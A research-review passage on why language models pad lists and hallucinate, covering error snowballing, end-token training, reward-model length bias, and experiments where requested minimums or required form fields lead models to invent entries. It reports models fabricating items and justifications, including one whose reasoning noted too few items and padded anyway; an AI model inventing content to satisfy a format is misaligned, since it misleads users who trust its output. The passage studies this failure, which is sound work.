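*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), the best-known account of error propagation, predates these experiments. It describes cases in which a model makes a false claim to support an earlier mistake. The researchers gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, on whether a number is prime, whether a US senator with a certain background ever existed, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. The models opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before working through the question. If that first word was wrong, they then wrote an explanation to match it. GPT-4, for instance, said that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 and 745 as its factors.

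When the researchers showed the models their false claims in a new conversation, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%. A gap in knowledge can't explain the errors that the models recognised. Asking the models to think step by step prevented many wrong answers, but in about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still failed, its reasoning contained false claims of the same kind.

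A list entry rarely has to justify the one before it, but it may have to fit the opening line. If a model writes "Here are ten films by Jacques Tati" and stops at six, it contradicts that line, and inventing titles to reach ten avoids the contradiction. In the work of Ivgi and colleagues, the prompts already included such a line.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for snowballing, using long answers from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was between 1.08 and 1.71 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, and the ratio grew with model size. In the 8-billion-parameter model, about 29% of the claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, which implies about 50% of those that followed an unsupported one. This clustering is compatible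 with the GPT-4o result, but its cause is disputed, since two neighbouring claims may both be unsupported because the model knows little about their subject.

The error rate also rose towards the end of an answer, and the relative increase was largest in large models. On one set of open-ended questions, the error rate of Qwen3-32B started at 11% and rose by 153%, to about 28%. Qwen3-0.6B started at 63% and rose by 14%, to about 72%. Chakrabarti concludes that larger models are less reliable, but Qwen3-32B ended with a much lower error rate than Qwen3-0.6B started with, and its relative increase is so large partly because it started from a low rate.

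To test whether one error leads to another, Chakrabarti ran a stronger model alongside the smaller one as it wrote each answer. Where the two disagreed sharply about the next token, the software suppressed the candidates on which their disagreement was unusual, while keeping their average disagreement the same. In six models, this reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. Applying it only between one unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. So what a model writes just after an error affects whether another follows. But the tokens to suppress are chosen partly using the stronger model's knowledge, so some of the improvement may come from that knowledge rather than from breaking a chain of errors.

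### Late errors with the source in view

Late errors persist even when the facts are in the prompt, which suggests that running out of known facts is not their only cause. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise long documents, then divided each summary into fifths and scored how well the source supported each part, from 0 to 1. For long summaries of Wikipedia text of about 8,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61. The last fifth scored lowest even though the source still held plenty of unused facts when it began.

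Summaries by people did not show this decline. In a set of news articles, their scores dipped in the middle and recovered, so the nature of summaries can't fully explain the decline. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model's attention shifts from the source to the text it has already written. Llama gave nearly four times as much attention to the last sentence of its summary as to the first or middle one. Mistral 7B, the one model that usually showed no late decline, spread its attention evenly. This is a correlation based on two models, but a more practical test gives the explanation some support. When Llama summarised the document in pieces and then merged the results, the gap between the score for the last fifth and the average score for the other fifths fell from 10.3 points to 2.0.

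This is an exception to the long-context result for GPT-4o, but it concerns outputs of up to 45 sentences that have to stay close to a source. It could matter when a model extracts a long list from a long document. It matters less when a model lists ten films from memory, because there is no source for its attention to drift away from. It also doesn't explain the padding in Barali and Paudel's task, where the source was a single email.

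Image descriptions provide evidence on the other side, because researchers can control how much there is to describe. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied how three large vision-language models (LVLMs) describe pictures. Objects that were not in the picture usually appeared late in a description. When the researchers cropped 500 photographs to about a third of their area, the invented objects appeared earlier. They also appeared earlier when the prompt already contained two sentences about the picture and asked for other details, and earlier still with each sentence added to the prompt.

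Zheng and colleagues conclude that context, not length itself, drives these errors. In their account, a model tends to produce a complete description that is consistent with its earlier text without repeating it, and it fills in objects when it has recognised too few. This is similar to running out of known members in a list, because cropping the image and describing some objects in advance both leave fewer real objects to mention.

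Their results also suggest that the fillers are not arbitrary. Across five different prompts for the same image, only about 30% of the invented objects appeared in just one answer. The same few candidates seem to rank just below the real ones, as the near neighbours do in the Tati calculation. To elicit such objects, the researchers replaced the end token of a finished description with "There is also". They chose this point because the model had already mentioned most of what it recognised, so the next object it named was especially likely to be invented.

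## Why the model does not stop: the end token and learned length

A model can stop after any entry unless someone overwrites the end token, as Zheng and colleagues did. It pads the list when it starts another entry after listing all the members it has learned.

### The arithmetic of stopping

Suppose the end token has probability s right after the last known member and after each entry added beyond it, and that the software samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The model then adds at least k entries with probability (1 − s)ᵏ, and (1 − s)/s entries on average.

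| Chance of stopping at each boundary | At least one padded entry | At least two | Average number added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 81% | 9.0 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 49% | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 16% | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 1% | 0.1 |

A model that stops 60% of the time after the last true member would still pad 40% of its lists. Raising the probability of stopping after every item doesn't solve this, because it also cuts off true members. If a model knows all six of Jacques Tati's films but stops with probability 0.3 after each one, it reaches the sixth only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). To list all six and then stop, it needs a stopping probability near zero after each of the first five films and near one after the sixth.

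With greedy decoding, the outcome is all or nothing. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2026) expresses the condition as a margin, the end token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token:

m = z(end) − max z(other)

The answer ends at the first point where m is above zero, so an end token with a probability of 0.3 is never chosen over a line break with a probability of 0.7.

A list itself contains little information about where the end token should become likely. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) argues that a model listing items freely has no principled way to determine whether the list is complete, and so misses some items and repeats others. The model has, however, learned how long answers usually are.

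### A length set before the first entry

Before the model writes anything, it already has some information about how long its answer will be. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple weighted sums of a model's internal numbers, to predict the length of an answer from the last token of the prompt. They used three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On ordinary questions, the probe's error was 57% to 88% of the error from always guessing the median length. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, the probe's error was 44 tokens, compared with 58 for the median guess.

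A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so the researchers tested the effect of changing Llama's internal state as it solved maths problems. Adding the probe's direction made the answers longer, and subtracting it made them shorter. The length estimate also changes as the model writes. In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, it rose by an average of 73 tokens at the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction. Tracking the estimate could show whether it falls when a model runs out of list members it knows, but the datasets contained no lists of facts.

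DiffusionGemma, a different kind of model that drafts all positions of an answer at once and refines them over several steps, shows the early estimate more plainly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that when researchers asked the model to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it predicted with near certainty after the first step that every position beyond the 55th would be empty. Most of the words were still undecided at that point, and the final answer had 50 tokens.

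This evidence concerns length in tokens, and a list of ten short titles may have fewer tokens than a list of five with descriptions. Still, it suggests that a model can begin a list of Tati's films with a rough length already set, however many films it can recall.

### Where the expected length comes from

Models may first learn how long lists should be from pretraining. Web pages often have top-ten lists, and reference works tend to give complete sets, so a model could learn both to favour round numbers and to continue until a set is complete. This remains a guess, since no study seems to have counted the lengths of lists in pretraining text. In both kinds of text, where a list ends depends on its writer's knowledge or purpose, not on what the model remembers.

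There is better evidence that models learn length from later training. *The Devil is in the EOS* (Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva, 2025) studied image-captioning models that wrote only about ten words, like the captions they were trained on. (EOS stands for "end of sequence", the usual name for the end token.) The further training consisted only of lowering the probability of the end token wherever a caption ended. On one test set, captions from Google's PaliGemma grew from 10 to 21 words, and a score for accuracy and completeness rose from 39.8 to 48.1. The model could detect more in the images than it had been describing, so the old stopping point came from the training captions. The longer captions also contained more hallucinations.

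Instruction data can push the other way when its authors know more than the model. Suppose a training answer lists all six of Tati's films and the model recalls only four. After the fourth, the correct next token in the training text is a line break. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, and its gradient with respect to the end token's logit is:

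- p(end) wherever the text continues
- p(end) − 1 where the text ends

Gradient descent lowers the end token's logit wherever the training text continues, and lowers it more when the model gave the end token a higher probability. Over many lists, this trains the model to keep going past the point where its own knowledge ends.

When the teacher is another model, a technical mismatch can have a similar effect. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and learns from the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each token. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) describes two Gemma 3 models, a teacher and a student, that tended to end answers with different tokens. Training on the teacher's probabilities suppressed the student's own end token, and its answers grew longer. Treating the two tokens as equivalent restored reliable stopping, so the extra length came from the mismatch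 and not from what the student knew.

### Captions that describe more than the model can see

*Less is More* (Yue, Zhang and Jin, 2024) studied the gap between what the training data mentions and what the model can see in systems that describe images. The models are old now, but the problem closely resembles the one with lists. To make the training descriptions, a language model had combined notes from several annotators or vision programs into long paragraphs. Some of the objects mentioned were too small or too easily confused for the trained model to make out. In the second half of training, LLaVA 7B assigned less and less probability to the end token at the points where the descriptions ended.

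The researchers then tested what the end token's probability depends on. For each prediction, they multiplied the attention weights by the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights, which shows how sensitive the prediction is to each earlier token. Predictions of words in the middle of a sentence depended about as much on that sentence as on all the earlier ones, while predictions of the end token depended mostly on the earlier sentences, as expected if stopping reflects how much the whole text has covered.

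To test this, the researchers kept the text the same length and changed what LLaVA-1.5 7B could see. Covering the image with random noise, which left less to describe, made the end token more likely. Placing a second, unrelated image beside the first made it less likely. Hiding the first 30 tokens of the description from the model also made it less likely, as though the objects mentioned there had not yet been described. Position in the text can't explain these changes because it stayed constant. The model had evidently kept some ability to stop once it had described what it saw, although its training data worked against this.

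### Selective EOS Supervision

Yue and colleagues' remedy, Selective EOS Supervision, removes the pressure against stopping. Where the training text continues, they leave the end token out of the probability calculation:

p(y) = exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z_j), summed over every token j except the end token

Here y is the correct next token and z is a logit. The loss is still −log p(y). The calculation includes the end token as usual where the text really ends.

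If the model gives 0.6 to the line break and 0.4 to the end token after the fourth Tati film, the standard loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, and training reduces it by making the end token less likely. If the end token is left out of the calculation, the line break's probability becomes 0.6/0.6, or 1. The loss is then zero, so training there doesn't make the end token less likely.

The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5 7B this way for one pass through the data and tested it on 500 photographs.

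| Training | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of all objects mentioned | Recall of real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.0% | 15.4% | 77.1% |
| Further training on 23,000 detailed captions | 40.2% | 12.3% | 75.7% |
| Further training on all 150,000 instruction examples | 36.8% | 11.3% | 74.3% |

Further training with the standard loss left hallucination at about its original level, so the improvement came from the changed loss.

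The captions in the second row were about a fifth shorter than the original ones. Invented objects tend to come late in a caption, so any method of shortening might have helped. Yue and colleagues therefore also tried cutting off each caption after a fixed share of its words and, separately, adjusting the end token's score with a length penalty. Both reduced hallucination, but they either reduced it less than the selective method did or lost more real objects. The selective method mostly removed invented objects. Of the 337 objects that the original model mentioned and the caption-trained one left out, 244 (72%) were invented, compared with 15.4% of all the objects the original model mentioned.

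With this method, the loss no longer discourages stopping too soon wherever the text continues. When the researchers used it to tune the older LLaVA 7B from scratch, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 35.4% to 24.2%, but recall also fell, from 64.8% to 55.9%. With an equal mix of the two losses, 26.6% of captions had an invented object and recall was 57.5%. In a list, the same drop in recall would mean leaving out real members.

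They also filtered the training data while keeping the standard loss. A reference model scored each training example by how strongly it would discourage stopping, minus how strongly it would encourage it. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest scores cut the share of captions with an invented object from 35.4% to 27.0%, again with lower recall. Removing the 20% with the lowest scores nearly doubled the average output length, from 57.8 to 100.6, although the average length of the training descriptions barely changed (from 178.3 to 176.8). Each result comes from a single run, and removing a random 20% also raised the average output length to 68.9, so small differences mean little. The near doubling is harder to dismiss, and it means that a model does not simply copy the average length of its training answers. It also matters where those answers continue or end relative to what the model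 can perceive.

Yue and colleagues left text-only models for future work, and no one seems to have published a trial on text-only lists since. The closest later work, *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026), trained a model to write medical reports from scans. Improving how the model handled medical content did not by itself make it stop in the right place. It also needed extra weight on the end token during training. The untuned model wrote too little on one dataset and far too much on another, so only shortening or only lengthening its reports would not have been enough.

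The selective method may not work as well for lists from memory. An image model can compare its text with the image throughout, but a model listing Tati's films can compare its list only with what it recalls. The method can preserve a signal that the known films have run out only if the model has such a signal.

### Preference training and longer answers

The last stage of tuning often uses a reward model, which learns to score answers from comparisons between pairs of them. If the people or models making those comparisons prefer longer answers regardless of quality, the reward model can learn this length bias. Recent measurements of the bias mostly concern models rather than people.

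*Judging the Judges* (2026) gave model judges 50 pairs in which one answer was a longer version of the other with no new facts. Three judges favoured the longer version, with bias scores of +0.24 to +0.44 (zero means no preference). They also chose a complete answer over a truncated one 88% to 100% of the time. A judge could therefore mark down a short, accurate list both for its length and because it may mistake a complete list of six for a truncated one. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that, for judges that assess images and text together, wordiness distorted verdicts more than the order of the answers did.

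The effect on a trained model can be large. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, doubled the average answer of Qwen3-8B on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A modified method kept the average at 1,178 tokens while raising the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, so better answers did not require the extra length. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports the same problem with reward models that scored long reasoning above better, shorter reasoning. Tests before training often failed to prevent it, so the developers monitored length during training and recalibrated the reward model when it drifted.

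Newer reward models don't all favour length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, using correct answers of about 171 words and wordier versions of about 477. An older model rewarded the wordier versions, while several leading ones penalised them, sometimes so heavily that a concise wrong answer scored higher. Their developers had selected training data to remove the old bias and had overcorrected. But all five scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they expressed doubt. Training a language model on such scores would do little to encourage warnings that a list may be incomplete.

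Penalising length does not necessarily remove false content. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward that fell as its answers grew longer. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got more open trivia questions wrong. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy did not change.

None of these experiments counted list entries. A preference for longer answers could produce more entries or just more words about each one. The *ListQA* results are also evidence against a general push towards longer lists, since three tuned models wrote very short lists more often than their base versions did.

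### Default list lengths

No study seems to have trained models on lists of different lengths and then measured how many entries they write when the prompt gives no number. The closest evidence comes from tasks where the correct number of entries is known. On Barali and Paudel's documents, about a third of lists were too long even when the prompt gave no number, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of learned length from mistakes about which entries belong.

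Comparing models on the same texts gives a better idea of their defaults. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), models looked for errors in 123 passages. When the prompt gave no number, GPT-5.4 reported an average of 7.3 errors too many, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 2.9 too many and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.2. Two Gemini models reported too few. Since the passages were identical, the differences come from the models, though some may just apply a broader definition of error.

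Models tend to make the opposite error on multiple-choice questions with several right answers. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on questions with about 3.6 correct options on average. Nearly all the models selected too few, and even the best at choosing the right number did so only 48% of the time. Telling three of the models how many options were correct raised their rate of fully correct answers from 33.0% to 53.95%, with almost no change in precision, so much of their difficulty was in deciding how many to select. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models had learned from tests with only one right answer. If so, a model's default length depends on the format, and a model that selects too few options could still pad a list of films.

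### Counting the entries

To stop at a requested number, the model must also keep track of how many entries it has written. This is easy in a numbered list because the last number is in the text, but harder in bulleted lists and most machine-readable formats, which don't number their entries.

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven open models, mostly from 2024, to count the items in lists of 3 to 15. On lists of common English words, accuracy ranged from 30% to 89%. The errors followed patterns. For example, Qwen 2.5-32B was right every time on one group of ten-item lists but only 5% of the time on lists of eleven, for which it usually answered 12. When Llama 3.1-70B was wrong, its answer was nearly always too low. If it also undercounted its own output, it would write more items than requested.

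The models usually represented the correct count internally even when their answer was wrong. A linear probe recovered the true number in 85% to 96% of those cases, compared with about 7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The error seems to arise late, when the model converts the count into an answer. The experiment did not test whether an internal count can affect when a model produces the end token, but in a small recurrent network, at least, it can. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* found that the network's state carried the number of steps remaining in a copying task, and that shifting the state made the network stop one copy earlier without changing what it wrote before then.

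Newer models can count further. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical symbols and recorded the length at which each stopped being right most of the time. The median length was 50 and the highest was 627. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Reasoning gave no median improvement in the 77 models tested with and without it, although it used about 224 times as many tokens. Beyond their limits, models often answered with round numbers.

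Identical symbols are especially hard to count because nothing distinguishes one from the next, and changing only the separator cut one model's limit from 89 to 19. The models in Ait Hou and colleagues' test did better with random strings than with common words, possibly because random strings are easier to tell apart. Film titles should be fairly distinct too, so for most recent models, miscounting probably explains little of the padding in a list of ten. It could matter when a user asks for a hundred names without numbering.

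## How a requested number makes models pad

A model that can count the titles it lists can also try to reach a requested number, such as ten. In October 2026, Barali and Paudel tested how much padding this causes by requesting different numbers of items from the same documents. No one seems to have run a similar test on lists that models write from memory.

### One document, eight prompts

The researchers used 558 short texts from nine sets that people had already annotated. The models had to find, for example, the requests in an email, the purchases on a receipt, the medications in a case report or the direct speech in a passage from a novel. Each text had between zero and six true items. To check the answer lists, both researchers counted the items in 40 texts without seeing the lists. One researcher's counts matched the lists on 35 texts, and the other's matched on 38.

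Each prompt contained an instruction such as "List all the requests.", a schema and the text. The requested count, k, was 1, 3 or 5, and the eight conditions differed in how the prompt stated it:

- no count at all
- a maximum of k in the schema
- "up to k" in the instruction
- "exactly k" in the instruction
- a minimum of k in the schema
- the same minimum, plus a line telling the model to list all available items if there are fewer than k ("fewer is fine")
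- the same minimum, enforced by the software
- the enforced minimum, plus permission to write "N/A"

If the schema's minimum of k entries is shown to the model but not enforced, the model can still end the list early. Software can prevent this in JSON, the format used here, by removing the closing bracket that ends a list from the available tokens until the list has k entries.

The main test covered eight open models with 0.8 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, Olmo 3.1, Ministral 3 and gpt-oss families. Reasoning was off, except in gpt-oss, which can't turn it off and ran at low effort. Six more open models on hosted services, most of them much larger, served as a comparison. After a pilot, the researchers registered their hypotheses and measures publicly before the full run, so they could not pick the most striking measure afterwards. The main one was:

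length change = entries with a minimum of k − entries with no count

Both lists come from the same model and the same text. If the model mistakes a sign-off for a request regardless of the prompt, the mistake appears in both lists and cancels out.

### What a minimum adds

These are the pooled results for texts with fewer true items than requested, at k = 3 and k = 5.

| Condition | Lists that over-count | True items left out |
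|---|---|---|
| No count | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| Maximum in the schema | 35.7% | 20.9% |
| "Up to k" in the instruction | 42.7% | 20.0% |
| "Exactly k" in the instruction | 50.9% | 21.6% |
| Minimum in the schema | 55.4% | 18.2% |
| Minimum, with "fewer is fine" | 31.0% | 24.3% |
| Enforced minimum | 90.1% | 8.6% |
| Enforced minimum, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 13.6% |

Showing models a minimum number of entries raised the share of lists that were too long by about 20 percentage points and added 0.62 entries per list on average. The effect was largest in Gemma 4 31B, which listed too many entries for 14.4% of the texts when shown no count and for 62.5% when shown a minimum. The two smallest models did not clearly write longer lists, and one of them often wrote lists that the scoring software could not read. All six additional hosted models wrote longer lists when shown a minimum.

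Models sometimes list too many items even when the prompt gives no number, so Barali and Paudel also looked at only the texts for which a model had written a list of the right length without one. Adding a minimum to the prompt made 35.2% of those lists too long, while adding a maximum made only 5.0% too long. The maximum changes the prompt just as much, so the padding comes from the minimum rather than from the presence of a number. A minimum added no entries when the text already contained enough true items.

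Raising the minimum from 3 to 5 added 0.61 entries, or about 0.3 for each extra entry requested, so the models did not simply fill every place. Still, the share of lists with exactly k entries rose from 5.6% to 35.5%.

Asking for "up to k" entries made lists shorter on average because it cut many very long ones, and the share of lists with more than k entries fell from 17.4% to 6.6%. But it also made short lists longer, bringing them closer to k, so more of them exceeded the true number. Average length alone would not have shown this padding. Over all the texts, "up to k" still gave the best balance of precision and recall, with an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.53 when the instruction gave no count.

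Large minimums are rare. Of 9,542 real schemas in a public collection, 7.7% require at least one item in a list of text entries or records, and only 0.3% require two or more. But even a minimum of one causes padding when a text has no true items. On the 105 such texts, models listed at least one entry 34.9% of the time when given no count, 42.3% when shown the minimum and 82.4% when it was enforced.

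### What fills the extra places

When models were shown a minimum number of items, 62.9% of the extra entries were items from the document that were of the wrong kind. For example, when asked for at least three purchases from a receipt that listed one, Qwen3.5-9B returned the purchase, "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL". Another 7.5% were true items that the model had split in two. The software classed 29.5% as invented, but only 69% of those labels were right, and correcting for its errors lowers the share to 23.4%. In one case report, Ministral 3 14B listed the three medications, then added a contrast agent and a sedative that were not in the text, marking each "(if applicable)".

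For the hosted models the invented share was only 5.6%. With a document at hand, these models padded almost entirely with real text.

A developer can catch some padding by checking whether each entry appears word for word in the document. Almost no invented entries passed this test, but 46.6% of all the extra entries did when the model was shown a minimum number of entries. The test also rejected about a fifth of the true entries, partly because items from meetings were summaries, not quotations.

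An enforced minimum rules out short lists, but it doesn't make padding certain. The 10% of lists that did not over-count mostly reached the minimum with repeats or placeholders, which Barali and Paudel do not count as entries. Enforcement also halved the share of true items left out, to 8.6%, since a longer list has more chances to include them. Someone who plans to check every entry by hand might accept more invented entries in return for fewer omissions.

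### Remedies and their costs

On average, the "fewer is fine" line brought over-counting slightly below its level without a requested count, but the share of true items left out rose from 17.0% to 24.3%. The effect varied widely between models. In Gemma 4 31B, the line almost removed the effect of the minimum, leaving 16.0% of lists too long, without increasing the share of missed items. In Olmo 3.1 32B, it cut over-counting to 18.7% but raised the share of missed items from 11.5% to 34.6%. In Qwen3.5-27B, 42.2% of lists were still too long, compared with 23.1% without a count. Four of the hosted models also still wrote longer lists than they did without a count.

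Letting the models write "N/A" gave them a truthful way to reach an enforced minimum, and the share of lists with padding fell from 90.1% to 51.0%. The smallest model hardly used the option and padded 89.6% of its lists. Ministral 3 14B padded only 24.3%, but it also left out 29.4% of the true items, up from 9.9% without the option, which suggests that it sometimes wrote "N/A" in place of items it could have listed.

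**Re-asking.** Many software libraries check a reply against the schema and, if it fails, send it back with the error message. Barali and Paudel did this once for each list that fell short of the minimum. Of the lists they sent back to Qwen3.5-9B, 10.0% had over-counted before and 69.0% did afterwards. For Kimi K3, a large hosted model, the share rose from 14.0% to 78.3%. Gemma 4 31B did best. Its share rose from 11.2% to 44.0%, and in a further 30% of cases it indicated that the list was short. Models unsurprisingly comply, since the error message repeats the minimum. But developers add this retry to improve reliability, and it turns many correct lists into wrong ones. Barali and Paudel didn't test an error message that also allowed a shorter list.

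In three repeated runs, letting Qwen3.5-9B reason before answering raised its rate of over-counting under a shown minimum from 43–47% to 81–83%. Gemma 4 31B's rate rose from 61.8% to 66.1%. A search for typical phrases found that the reasoning mentioned having too few items in 88–89% of Qwen's padded answers. No one read the reasoning by hand, so the exact share is uncertain. But the result suggests that Qwen often padded after noticing the shortage, which neither a gap in recall nor a failure to count can explain.

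### Forms with nothing true to enter

The texts in that experiment always offered some real words to copy. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, instead gave thirteen models inputs that contained no answer. One input was a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies but no text from any reply, and the model had to describe how people had reacted. It answered in one of three formats:

1. a few sentences of prose
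2. a JSON form in which every field accepted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value
3. a JSON form with required fields, namely a sentiment chosen from a fixed set, a list of themes with a minimum length, and a typical reaction

Any specific claim about the replies was invented, so software could score the forms without judging the content. The table gives the share of answers that contained such a claim.

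| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (refused 40 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (refused 39 of 53) |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect of the format most clearly. In prose, it almost always wrote that there was no information about the replies, but it invented a reaction in all 40 forms with required fields. The form made much less difference for most of the other models. Seven of the nine open models already invented reactions in at least 88% of their prose answers, so their rates could not rise much. The prose figures are less certain than the others because a language model judged the prose answers.

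Of the three Claude models, Haiku, the smallest, refused to fill in the form, Sonnet filled it in, and Opus mostly refused. Usman concludes that resistance comes from training, not scale. Results from three models with undisclosed training can't prove this, but they do show that a larger model is not always more resistant. Resistance also depended on the subject. When the input was a support ticket for a phone call that nobody had transcribed, none of the three, including Sonnet, invented anything in any format.

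When fields were required, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's sentiment in all 20 support tickets but never invented a quotation, writing instead that none was available. In the list of complaints, which had a minimum length, it invented content in only 3 of 20 tickets. This suggests that a disclaimer can fit in such a list, although Usman groups these lists with fixed-choice fields as places where it doesn't. Each entry is presumably free text, so the model could write that no complaint was on record.

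This figure is the most relevant one in the study for padding, and it is much lower than the headline 100%. It comes from one model and 20 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. The case is also easy, since a ticket with no transcript makes the shortage obvious. An email with one request and room for three is harder, because the model has already found something to list. Barali and Paudel tested no closed models, but they cite this result as a reason to think closed models may pad less.

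Two further tests examined ways to prevent the inventions. In the first, five open models filled in forms whose format was enforced, with "insufficient evidence" as a permitted value. In 203 trials, they never chose that value in the three fields that described the reaction, but chose it 12 times in a field about how controversial the post was. Most of these models also invented reactions in prose, so the form was not the only cause. In the second test, an instruction not to infer sentiment cut inventions in prose from 39% to 4%, but made no difference to four of six models when the fields were required. The second test had only ten trials per model.

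Models do not always invent an answer when they lack one. For *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) wrote a long text about a fictional universe and asked five models 5,760 questions whose answers were not in it. The questions did not ask for a fixed number of items, and no model invented a fact. Near the limit of how much text they could handle, the models refused more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested in both studies, and it invented reactions in 55% of its prose answers about the social media post. So the kind of question matters as well as the format. A model can use a count of likes to guess people's opinions, but a text about imaginary guilds gives it no comparable clue to a missing detail.

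### A false count in the prompt

A number can also affect a list when the prompt presents it as a claim about the text instead of a demand. *Padding to k* used minimums that were too high for the document. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* instead told models how many grammatical errors a passage contained, and sometimes gave a false number. Each four-sentence passage came from an essay by a learner of English and had three to seven errors. One prompt overstated the number of errors by two, and another understated it by two.

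| Model | Extra errors reported with the higher number | Share of the four-error difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.74 | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.61 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.54 | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.29 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.14 | 4% |

The GPT and Claude models repeated the higher number exactly in 93% to 100% of their answers. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only "theirselves" when the prompt gave no number. When told there were six, it listed that error again and added five that did not exist, four of them spaces before punctuation marks. It still missed the other three real errors.

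False numbers barely affected the two Gemini models, but these models reported too few errors under every prompt. Their results could reflect resistance to a false number or just a strong tendency to write short lists, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

A stated number can set the length of a list, shortening it as well as lengthening it. In another passage, which contained four errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 11 when given no number but only two when told that there were two. GPT-5.4 reported so many extra errors without a number that even the inflated number shortened its lists.

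Giving the models the true number of errors had much less effect on which errors they found. The study repeated the test with 83 passages, this time asking for a corrected text, and compared the corrections with those of human annotators. Giving the true number raised the score for agreement on the count by 0.22 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the score for the corrections by only 0.04, so a list of the right length can still contain the wrong entries.

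On a score that gives precision more weight than recall, all four GPT and Claude models did best when the prompt understated the number of errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, scored 0.56 with the low number, 0.51 with the true one and 0.46 with the high one. This would be expected if models list the errors they are surest of when asked for only a few. Asking for fewer items than exist may produce a more accurate but less complete list.

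### Asking for more than exists, from memory

All of these experiments gave the model a text to work from. The largest test of recall from memory is an older one by Ravichander and colleagues, with 1,084 requests for more items than exist. Its prompts told the model to write "no response" if it could not answer. The results varied widely, and larger models were not consistently better. The last column comes from another part of the same benchmark, in which the prompt asked the model to say how many items met a condition and then list them, without suggesting a number.

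| Model | Impossible requests answered | False entries in those answers | False entries with no number suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33% | 80% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 | 38% | 68% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 39% | 65% | 63% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55% | 74% | 69% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80% | 88% | 81% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 81% | 87% | 65% |
| Llama 2 13B | 95% | 88% | 78% |
| RedPajama 3B | 99% | 87% | 86% |

The false entries in the third column may often be real continents or planets that the model misjudged, rather than fillers added to reach the requested count. Across all 14 models, the average share of false entries was 83% for the impossible requests and 78% when the prompt suggested no number. The two sets of questions are not matched, so the five-point gap is only a rough guide to the effect of the number. Both error rates are probably high largely because of the conditions themselves, such as containing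 a given letter. Models read tokens, not letters, and these models were poor at spelling tests of this kind.

Newer models still accept false premises, though the evidence does not concern counts. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models with questions that took false claims for granted to increasing degrees. From the weakest level to the strongest, the accuracy of Qwen 3 8B fell from 74.7% to 36.5% without reasoning and from 80.0% to 55.2% with it. Reasoning helped here but made padding worse for Qwen3.5-9B, possibly because reasoning can expose a false claim about the world, while a minimum in a schema looks like a requirement, and a model may just use the extra reasoning to find a better way to meet it.

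There is good experimental evidence that requesting a number causes padding in extraction, but only indirect evidence that it does in recall from memory. Ivgi and colleagues' prompts for 25 items led to many false entries, but models also wrote false entries when the prompt gave no number. Models can ignore a minimum in both settings. Gemma 4 31B sometimes did so on *ListQA*, and in extraction it stayed below the shown minimum on 38% of the texts that were too short to meet it.

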